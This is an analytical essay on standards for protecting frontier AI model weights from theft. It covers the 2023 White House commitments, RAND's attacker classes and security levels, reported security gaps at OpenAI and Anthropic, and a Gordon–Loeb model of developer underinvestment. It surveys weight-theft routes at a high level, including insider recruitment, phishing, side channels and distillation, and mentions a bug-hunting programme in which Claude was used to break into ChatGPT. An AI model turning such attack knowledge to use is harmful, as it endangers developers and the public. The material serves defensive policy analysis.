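# Self-referential standards of care for securing frontier AI model weights

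## Three ways to say how well model weights must be protected

A standard of care states how much precaution one party owes to others. Most standards set that level by something outside the party, either a written measure or what a sensible person in the same position would do. A self-referential standard sets it by the party's own conduct. It requires someone who holds a dangerous thing to guard it at least as well as they guard what they value most. In 2023 the US government secured promises of roughly this kind from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises covered the weights of unreleased frontier models, where "frontier" means the most capable at the time.

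Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They determine what the model can do, and thieves can reach them over a network or by getting physical access to the machines that hold them (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Because weights are a file, a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The developer may therefore not notice the theft, and nobody can take back a copy once it is on someone else's disks.

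The copy also comes without the developer's safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Someone who runs a stolen copy on private hardware faces none of these checks. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes this danger. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, likewise concludes in a policy proposal called the Advanced AI Framework that even a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if somebody can steal or quietly copy it.

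### Why a developer may spend too little

Part of the loss from a theft falls on the developer, whose rivals may get for free a model it spent heavily to train. The rest is external harm, which falls on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with the stolen model's help. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop adding security once another dollar spent saves it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would have saved outsiders a hundred. It therefore underinvests, spending less on security than would minimise the total cost to everyone.

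But better security would place a large burden on the companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take five years of research and massive investment, and for that reason calls the companies' incentives misaligned. In Mehta's account, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, said better protection would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can access. All of these measures can slow work on the next model, and a company racing its competitors may mind the delay more than the expense.

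Some evidence suggests that the leading companies' security does fall short. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported reviews that put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a scale from RAND, a US research institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) notes, however, that Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and that Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. But Anthropic had already conceded much the same thing in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company said that its protections do not address sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel techniques, and that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

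Weak security does not by itself prove underinvestment. Past some point, another dollar of protection would prevent less than a dollar of total harm, and nobody has shown where that point lies for a frontier developer. The argument rests on the gap between who pays for protection and who suffers from a theft, and on a threat that is probably growing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as developers verify their customers more strictly and make it harder to imitate a model from its answers, because both steps make a stolen copy more attractive by comparison. A developer that tightens these other safeguards therefore has more reason to guard its weights. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do a lot more and should be required to.

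### Three standards

A requirement needs a level, and a drafter can get one from the developer, from the developer's peers or from a written specification.

An own-assets standard requires the developer to protect the dangerous asset at least as well as its own most valued assets. A clause might read, "The developer shall protect covered model weights at least as well as it protects its most valuable trade secrets." The trade secrets in that clause are the benchmark asset, the asset whose protection sets the required level. This standard is attractive because the drafter doesn't need to know much about security. The company has already worked out how to protect what it cares about, and if it later buys better protection for its secrets, the duty rises without anyone amending the rule. But relying on the company's judgment is also the standard's weakness, because a company decides how well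 to guard its secrets based on what their loss would cost the company, without counting harm to others.

A reasonable-care standard requires the precautions that a reasonable developer would take, which courts and regulators often judge by what the industry does. An example is "The developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the theft of covered model weights." The standard can take external harm into account, since a reasonable person thinks about bystanders. But if a court or regulator looks only at common practice, and every company in the industry spends too little on security, a company can comply while spending too little.

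A fixed-level standard requires a stated level of security regardless of what the developer or its rivals do. The drafter can define the level by a list of controls ("Two authorised people shall approve every access to covered model weights") or by the attackers the developer must stop ("The developer shall be able to prevent theft by an organised criminal group"). Developers find it much easier to promise controls than results. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February of that year, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, who will adapt. This commitment resembles the own-assets standard, except that the benchmark is the company's past protections rather than its other property, so it only prevents the company from weakening its security.

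Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework fits none of these types. It would have the law require a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Those consequences presumably include harm to outsiders, so this standard addresses underinvestment more directly than a comparison with trade secrets does. But it doesn't specify a level of security, so someone still has to decide which locks, approvals and network rules the consequences call for. Under Anthropic's proposal the developer would do that first, describing its programme to the public in general terms and to a government agency in detail on request. Unless the agency wrote its own specification, the duty would in practice be much like reasonable care.

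### The 2023 commitment, limb by limb

The best-known attempt at an own-assets rule for weights is the third of eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the commitments in July 2023. The third commitment's three sentences appear under a heading about investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, meaning employees, contractors or partners with legitimate access to a developer's systems or premises. They contain several promises of more than one type, though people often cite them as a single promise.

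The general duty is to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", especially for cybersecurity and insider threats. This is a loose own-assets rule, because it puts the weights in a class of assets but lets the company decide how to treat that class. "Core" is also broader than "most valuable", so it may cover a good deal of intellectual property that the company guards casually.

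Companies will also give access only to people whose job function requires it. This is a fixed control because it doesn't depend on how the company handles its other property, and an outsider could in principle check it against a list of names. However, the company writes the job descriptions, so it decides how many people qualify.

The duty to detect insider threats has the plainest self-referential language. Each company will set up a "robust" detection programme, consistent with the protections it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". "Consistent" is weaker than "equal", so a programme could be somewhat thinner than the company's protection of trade secrets and still be consistent with it. But "robust" also sets a kind of minimum, though the text does not define the word. A company with feeble protection for its trade secrets would arguably break the promise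 even if it gave the weights exactly the same protection. The comparison with the company's most valuable secrets applies only to insider detection. For protection against outside hackers, the benchmark is the vaguer "core intellectual property".

The storage requirement has no such comparison. The companies must store and work with weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release. The text doesn't say what the security must be appropriate to, and the natural reading is something close to reasonable care. Because the requirement covers only "unsanctioned" release, a company that chooses to publish its weights breaks no promise. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had agreed to release weights only when they intended to, with no detail on how they should make that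 decision.

Anyone judging whether a signatory has kept the commitment must therefore apply several separate tests. A company could protect its model weights as well as it protects its trade secrets and still keep the weights in an environment that no expert would call appropriate.

### Which models the commitment covers

The commitment on weights applies only to models within its scope, which changed between the two rounds. In July 2023 it covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier defined by GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round in September, which added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The text for that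 round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the wording on weights but covers models more powerful overall than the most advanced model that the signatory itself has produced. The scope probably changed because few of the new signatories were about to overtake GPT-4, so the July version would have left them with little or nothing to protect.

The two thresholds give different answers in some cases that matter.

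| Model | July 2023 scope | September 2023 scope |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model already on the market, such as GPT-4 | Out | Out |
| A finished but unreleased model, stronger than anything on the market and its maker's best | In | Out, if "produced" includes unreleased models |
| A new model that beats its maker's earlier ones but trails its rivals' | Out | In |
| A new model that is weaker overall than its maker's released models but unusually good at one dangerous task | Out | Out |

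The second row is a problem for a promise about unreleased weights, because under the September wording a company's best secret model could itself be the standard for comparison and so be exempt. The last row follows from the word "overall" in both texts, which could exclude a specialised model for designing pathogens from the commitment, however much harm its theft might do.

Both texts also use "current" without fixing a date. If it means current at signing, nearly every major model a signatory trained afterwards is in scope and stays there. If the threshold moves, a model leaves the July scope whenever a rival releases a better one, even though the older weights are no less dangerous. The September scope would cover no models under a moving threshold, because any model that surpassed its maker's most advanced one would immediately become the new threshold. Only a fixed date makes sense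 there, and a drafter who borrows this language should state the date.

"Unreleased" is similarly ambiguous. The July text counts GPT-4 among "released" models although OpenAI had not published its weights, so "released" there means available for use. If the word meant the same thing for weights, the commitment would lapse when a company starts selling access to a model, even though the weights are still secret and worth stealing. The better reading is that weights remain unreleased until the company publishes them.

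### Status in 2026

The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breach. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that he would not honour them in full and that federal pressure on the companies would ease. Trump then revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the revocation did not undo the commitments, which were a separate instrument, and that there was little public evidence that signatories had kept the one on weights.

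Since then the commitments seem to have faded, though no one has ended them. In March 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its website, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark replied that it still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). On Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, the notes linking its security work to outside commitments cite a G7 code of conduct and an industry alliance but not the 2023 text. This omission is only weak evidence that the commitments have faded, because the notes are not a complete list of the company's promises.

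It is debatable whether the end condition has been met. California now has a law on frontier developers, SB 53, and the framework Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with it covers the protection of weights. A signatory could argue that this law counts as regulation on substantially the same issue. But the July 2023 text describes the commitments as a first step towards binding rules and refers to bipartisan federal legislation, so one state's law is a doubtful substitute. The safer view is that the promises still formally stand, though there is very little to hold anyone to them.

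### When the weights are the benchmark asset

An own-assets rule assumes that the developer guards something else better than the weights. That is easy to believe of Apple or IBM, which have large businesses outside AI, but not of a company that sells little except access to its models. The White House fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces, called weights "the most essential part of an AI system", and Ee and O'Brien described them as the core intellectual property behind such systems. If that is right, then for these companies the central comparison in the 2023 commitment amounts to protecting their weights as well as they protect their weights, which any level of security satisfies.

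A developer of this kind may still have other secrets to compare, such as its training methods or the weights of the model it already sells. But it also chose how to protect those based on what it would itself lose. It is unclear what an own-assets rule can require of a company that values nothing more than the weights the rule is meant to protect.

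## Which attackers the protection has to stop

Comparing two assets inside one company cannot show whether either is safe, because that depends on who is trying to steal them. Judging an own-assets standard, or any other standard, requires a separate measure of a developer's security. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a widely used one, which grades security from SL1 to SL5 by the most capable attackers the developer can likely stop.

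RAND's argument for a common scale also applies to own-assets rules. General security frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, increasingly let each organisation decide what it needs. RAND (2024) considers this reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being. But organisations that decide for themselves can reach very different views of what strong security requires. If a theft would harm the public, one security team's eccentric view of the threat can hurt people far outside the company. An own-assets standard still relies on that team's judgement. A company that has never worried about foreign spies will not have protected its trade secrets from them, and the rule would let it leave its weights equally unprotected.

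A thief also avoids the cost of training the model, and running it is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring someone closer to a developer's weights. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, bypassing that system, attacks specific to AI, tapping or reaching well-separated networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted employees. Most security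 experts would be familiar with the majority of these vectors, and attackers have already used the vast majority against real organisations.

RAND then described five classes of operation, labeled OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each attack vector.

| Class | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | Vectors with at least a 60% chance of success |
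|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | 0 of 38 |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 13 |
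| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | 29 |

The counts in the last column are sums of RAND's scores, which are rough averages of expert opinion. The scores are for an average technology company with only widely available protections, so a well-defended AI developer should do better. A vector also counts as a success if it moves the attacker nearer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. But each score covers a single attempt, and the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

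Even an amateur has an estimated 40–60% chance of tricking an employee into handing over a password or opening a harmful file, and a criminal syndicate or a state has a chance of more than 80%. The estimated chance of getting an agent hired by the company is at most 20% for every class up to OC3, but it rises to 40–60% for an ordinary state operation and above 80% for a top-priority one. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals that equipment gives off by accident, have only a 40–60% chance of working for the most capable states.

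Nine of RAND's 38 attack vectors have at most a 20% chance of success for every class of attacker up to OC3, but a higher chance for at least one class of state operation. (RAND's text gives the number as eight.) Most of the nine exploit people, buildings or hardware, for example through planted employees, pressure on the organisation, armed break-ins or tampering with protected chips. A business whose trade secrets attract only rivals and criminals has had little reason to defend against any of these. If it protected its weights only as well as those secrets, a state could still use all nine.

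The estimates for states are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do but disagreed a good deal about OC4 and OC5. RAND thought its estimates were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it, partly because many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. It also warned against judging an attack by its full price, because a state that has already built hacking tools for other operations pays much less to reuse them.

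The classes may also have shifted since 2024, because they describe attackers partly by headcount and budget, and AI can now do some of the attackers' work. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using advanced AI tools to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes one of the tools, Artex, as able to automate attacks and target several organisations. If a tool like this lets three people do the work of ten, some OC2 attackers become OC3 attackers without spending more money.

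### From attackers to security levels

Each of the five levels is meant to stop one class of attacker, and each includes everything in the levels below it. RAND listed measures for each level as an estimate of the minimum needed to reach it.

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs. It consists mostly of protections that come with modern devices and commercial cloud services, together with habits such as multi-factor login and giving people only the access they need.
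- SL2 can likely stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target in mind. The developer keeps weights only on servers and never on staff laptops, guards its data centres, and brings in outsiders to review its defences.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer gathers its copies of the weights into a few controlled places and lets staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. It also runs an insider-threat programme and keeps two independent layers of security.
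- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading states. The weights sit in isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The company vets its investors and maintains four independent layers.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which is a weaker assurance than "likely". Except when they are serving users, the weights stay on a completely isolated network. Nobody gets unsupervised access, and there are eight independent layers.

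The promises in the 2023 White House commitment belong to different levels of this scale. Restricting access to people who need it is already part of SL1, while a programme against insider threats first appears at SL3. RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, and the SL2 measures do not address them.

The least protected route of attack determines a developer's security level. Excellent defences against hackers don't stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights, and RAND says explicitly that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Anyone applying an own-assets standard has to check for such gaps, because a company might protect its trade secrets very well against intruders but hardly at all against its own staff, and protecting the weights the same way would leave them exposed to staff.

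RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It believed nobody could defend an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Several measures on the SL5 list did not exist yet, although RAND had left out any that required novel research. It expected companies to need help from the national security community to implement them all, and some of the work might take years.

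The experts also disagreed about how much protection would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND's later work makes very strong protection seem more achievable, at least for some uses. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for sites that run trained models, with strict partitions between systems and with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Builders could start today with proven technology. But such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that updates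 its models often and serves a large public could not easily run all its services from such sites.

Securing existing data centres may be harder than building secure new ones. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an analysis that found today's top AI data centres vulnerable to model theft. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the analysis, told the magazine that dozens of sites could prove impossible to refit to the required level of security.

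A rule that requires developers to protect model weights as well as they protect their own trade secrets cannot require more security than those secrets have. If nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, no developer's trade secrets had SL5 protection, so the rule could not have required it for weights.

### When research secrets are the benchmark

For a developer with no large business outside AI, the most likely benchmark other than the weights themselves is its methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a more efficient way to train a model. They have clear commercial value, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level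 of performance about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which let a thief run one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

Insights are harder to protect than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a developer can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. An insight may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of the people who work on it. Participants in the study's expert workshop said that something as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

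Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new and specific to insights, including drawing information out of people in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside or outside the premises, and the risk from former employees. The experts considered several vectors feasible even for amateurs, such as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former staff, because these rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about human intelligence operations.

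This makes research secrets an awkward benchmark. If a rule requires the weights to be as hard to steal as the company's best insight, and a researcher could reveal that insight over dinner, the bar is very low, even if the company spends heavily on guarding it. Comparing spending might set a higher bar, but money spent on protecting one asset does little to protect the other. Rules about what researchers may discuss at conferences don't make a file of several terabytes harder to steal, and an insight short enough to fit in a paragraph can leak despite a limit on how fast data can leave a server. The fairest comparison is probably between the attackers that each kind of protection would stop, which is what RAND's levels are for.

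Even then, the benchmark can be lower than the level of security the weights need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Under an own-assets rule with insights as the benchmark, that organisation could let the security of its weights fall to level 2 and still comply.

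The reverse case is less worrying. In their framework, protecting insights well depends on protecting the models that use them, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A developer that guarded its insights against states would therefore have had to do much the same for its weights. But the developers that most need a demanding benchmark would have strong reasons not to set one by guarding their insights that well. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and move them into shielded facilities, which would probably disrupt ordinary work more than protecting weights would.

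### How secure OpenAI and Anthropic are

Accounts of the reviews that the Financial Times described in December 2026 differ slightly on how close the two companies come to SL3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places them "at or just below" that level. Faisal gives the same rating and attributes it to two people familiar with the matter, while Mehta puts the companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

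Under RAND's definitions, a developer at Security Level 3 (SL3) can likely stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee. A developer just below SL3 can stop most lone professionals but can't be relied on to stop a syndicate.

EconoTimes notes that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models, which limits its use for judging a promise about unreleased weights. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public access and installation at a customer's site as separate environments to protect. A developer could well be stronger in one than in another, so a single grade for the whole company does not show how well its newest model is protected.

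Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems also has some merit. Outsiders can't see many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as limits on who can access the weights and through what software. RAND itself wrote in 2024 that deciding which real systems meet which requirements is "a challenging and even controversial task".

Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or some state attackers, which helps to place the company on the scale. Faisal adds that the concession applies to models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that the state attackers not covered are those using novel chains of zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker).

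Anthropic cannot be at SL4, because its stated protections exclude states with zero-days. RAND estimates that an ordinary state operation has a 60–80% chance of having many such flaws available, so a developer that cannot handle them cannot claim to stop most of those operations. Whether Anthropic also misses SL3 depends on what it means by a sophisticated insider. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team, and if Anthropic's safeguards do not cover them, Rosen's description is right. If the phrase means only employees trained and equipped by a foreign intelligence service, the company could be at SL3. Either way, its stated protections do not cover the attackers who could do the most with a stolen model.

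Both companies have been adding defences. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that the labs have recruited from US intelligence, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA. These hires fit RAND's list for SL4, which includes experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Hiring is an early step, though, and the isolated storage and hardware limits on that list take much longer to build.

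### What outsiders have taken so far

Reports of AI "theft" conflate several losses. Someone who breaks into an account or a product can use the model until the developer notices and shuts them out, while someone who copies the weights can use it indefinitely. Distillation falls between the two, because a rival trains its own model to imitate another company's model using that model's answers, without obtaining the weights.

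SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) recounts allegations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used ChatGPT data to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. This is the best-known distillation case. Better security for stored weights would not have prevented the alleged distillation, because the data would have come through the product that OpenAI sells. RAND nevertheless counts distillation among its 38 attack vectors, so a rule based on RAND's idea of theft would cover it, but a rule only about copying files would not.

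Break-ins to products are another separate category, because a way into a product is not necessarily a way to its weights. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that in September 2026 participants in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's, which is evidence that flaws existed. Such programmes invite outsiders to find flaws so that the company can fix them, and RAND lists them as good practice from SL2 upwards.

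RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked irreversibly. It cites press coverage of leaks of Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak. Meta had already sent its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given a copy to an early-access customer, whose employee it blamed for the leak. Neither leak required an attacker to defeat the developer's own security, so they are weak evidence of how well a company would protect weights it had never shared. But they show why a rule has to cover every copy, including those on a customer's machines.

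In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and read employees' discussions about AI designs, according to a New York Times report that ZeroHedge's *Ex Trump NSC Official Fears OpenAI Completely Penetrated* relays. An own-assets rule might use research secrets like these, which staff discussed on those systems every day, as its benchmark. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI at that time to protect its weights as well as it protected those conversations, the order would have required very little.

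Older and richer companies have also had valuable information stolen. RAND cites Operation Aurora, in which targeted phishing emails gave hackers access to trade secrets at leading US companies, including Google. It also cites the theft of Microsoft source code by a group called Lapsus$, which came to light in 2022. Google and Microsoft both later signed the White House commitment on weights. RAND also describes a breach at LastPass, a password manager with a strong commercial reason to guard its customers' passwords. The breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had become available.

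These cases are a poor sample for judging how often a developer's defences hold, because they leave out undetected thefts and failed attacks. They probably also overrepresent clumsy or talkative attackers, since states usually try to stay hidden. But they do show that a company can fail to protect even the secrets it values most.

OpenAI's later behaviour suggests that competition can prompt a company to improve that protection. By July 2025 OpenAI had reportedly tightened its control of sensitive information and stepped up staff vetting. People close to the company told the Financial Times that this work had accelerated after DeepSeek released its model, according to SiliconANGLE. An own-assets rule would have extended some of that improvement to the weights, but only after a rival had given OpenAI a commercial reason to make it.

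## Calculating how much security each rule produces

OpenAI reportedly tightened its security faster after a rival gave it more to lose. A standard economic model of this kind of decision can estimate how much a developer would spend on security under each rule a drafter might choose. The amounts depend on numbers nobody knows, but some conclusions hold whatever those numbers are.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

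*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting valuable information, such as customer lists or strategic plans. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, interprets such information broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, and model weights fit that description.

Without extra security, an attack on the information succeeds with probability *v*, and a successful attack costs the firm *L*. (Gordon and Loeb also multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks at all. The example below treats an attack as certain.) The firm spends *z* on extra security, which lowers the chance of theft from *v* to *S*. Each further dollar helps, but less than the dollar before it, and no amount of money brings the chance to zero. One formula with these properties is

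S = v / (az + 1)^b

where *a* and *b* measure how much protection a dollar buys. Setting *b* to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. If *a* is 0.01 per $ million, the first $100 million halves the chance of theft, the next halving takes another $200 million, and the one after that takes $400 million.

The firm wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, which is S × L + z. One more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by avL / (az + 1)², so the firm keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. At that point

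az + 1 = √(avL)

and the firm has spent (√(avL) − 1) / a. If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar is a waste and the firm adds nothing. The square root makes firms respond weakly to larger losses, since a firm with four times as much to lose only halves its chance of theft.

Gordon and Loeb proved that for this formula, with *b* at least 1, and for one other formula, the firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of vL, the loss it would expect without extra security. With *b* = 1 the limit is 25%, because the ratio of spending to vL is (√x − 1) / x, where *x* is avL, and this ratio peaks when *x* is 4. The proof assumes that the firm already has basic security, so that new measures have no fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit of 1/e holds for every formula with diminishing returns. The proof also covers only the firm's own losses, so a developer spending at the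 limit could still be spending far too little to protect everyone else.

Gordon and Loeb's other formula, S = v^(az + 1), describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. In one of their numerical examples, the firm spends nothing on security if an attack would succeed more than about 70% of the time. They mention a company's plan to sell a business unit. News of the plan can leak from so many sources that monitoring them all may cost too much. An AI developer might likewise spend little on protecting its research secrets, however much it values them.

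In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, added external harm to the model. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) summarises their result: society's best level of investment is higher than the firm's when breaches spread. The calculation is the same except that *L* includes everyone's losses. If a theft costs society 50 times what it costs the firm, society's best value of az + 1 is √50 (about seven) times the firm's.

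### Whether firms underinvest in practice

In this model, any external harm makes a firm spend too little on security. Measuring the shortfall is much harder, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary companies rather than AI developers.

*Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) simulates an economy in which firms choose how much to invest in security and attackers choose whom to attack. The subsidy that maximised total output raised firms' investment by almost 11% on average. Without it, firms underinvested by a fairly small amount, but the size of that shortfall depends on how far damage spreads from one firm to the next. Contributors to The Hill estimate that these spillovers cost 3.8 times what the attacked firm loses. Baksy and Caratelli cite a similar figure for NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack whose initial damage grew about fourfold as it passed through supply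 chains.

Other evidence suggests that firms already bear most of the cost. Cyentia's *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) examined more than 1,500 incidents that spread to other companies and found that the firm at the centre bore most of the total cost. Its median loss was $4.7 million, about ten times the loss in incidents that stayed within one firm. However, downstream firms' losses have grown over time.

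Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, matched US public companies that had suffered 338 attacks with similar companies that had not. The attacked companies' operating and capital spending rose, their liabilities grew and their earnings fell. Some earlier studies of share prices found small losses, some found no effect and some found gains. A company that expects lower earnings after a breach has a reason to invest in security, but this doesn't show that it invests enough to protect other people.

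Estimates of the harm that ordinary breaches cause to outsiders range from less than the victim's own loss to about four times that loss. Stolen weights could be much worse, because the harm depends on what the thief does with the model and has little to do with the size of the developer's business.

Nobody can estimate these losses from past cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. (The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models involved copies that the companies had already shared.)

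### A worked example

This example uses round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements. A developer holds its model weights and a set of trade secrets, and the trade secrets are the benchmark asset.

- Without extra security, an attack on either asset succeeds half the time (*v* = 0.5).
- Security is equally productive for both assets (*a* = 0.01 per $ million).
- The developer would lose $2,000 million if someone stole the weights and $10,000 million if someone stole the trade secrets.
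- Theft of the weights would cost society $100,000 million in total, including the developer's own loss. Theft of the trade secrets would harm only the developer.

With no rule, the developer sets az + 1 for the weights at √(0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000) = √10, or about 3.16. It spends about $216 million on them, which leaves a 15.8% chance of theft. For the trade secrets, the same calculation gives √50, so the developer spends about $607 million and the chance of theft is 7.1%. A rule requiring it to protect the weights equally would therefore raise spending on them to $607 million and lower their chance of theft to 7.1%. Counting everyone's losses gives √500, which means spending about $2,136 million and leaves a 2.2% chance of theft.

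Matching the benchmark cuts the chance of theft by more than half, but the developer still spends less than a third of the best amount for society. The size of this gap depends on the external harm, which in this example is 49 times the developer's own loss. If the external harm were only 3.8 times that loss, the ratio that The Hill's contributors estimate for ordinary breaches, the best amount would be about $593 million, almost exactly what a developer matching the benchmark spends.

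If security spending is equally productive for the benchmark asset and the weights, an own-assets standard produces the right amount of spending when the asset's value to the developer equals the total harm that theft of the weights would cause. The rule does not ensure that these amounts are equal, so a drafter who relies on it is betting that the developer owns something valuable enough.

### When the rule adds nothing

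If the developer's losses are swapped, it would lose $10,000 million from a theft of the weights and $2,000 million from a theft of the trade secrets. A company that sells little except access to its models is probably in this position. The developer would already be spending $607 million on securing the weights and $216 million on securing the trade secrets, so it could comply with an own-assets rule without changing anything. If the theft of the weights would still cost society $100,000 million, the developer would be spending about $1,500 million too little on securing them.

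This result does not depend on the figures. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for a given vulnerability, a firm's best level of spending always rises with the loss it faces, as long as extra security has diminishing returns. A developer therefore protects its most valued asset at least as well as any other asset that is equally vulnerable and equally costly to protect. If the weights are its most valued asset, the developer already meets the standard. This remains true even if a theft would do more harm to outsiders, because the developer does not count that harm when deciding how much to spend.

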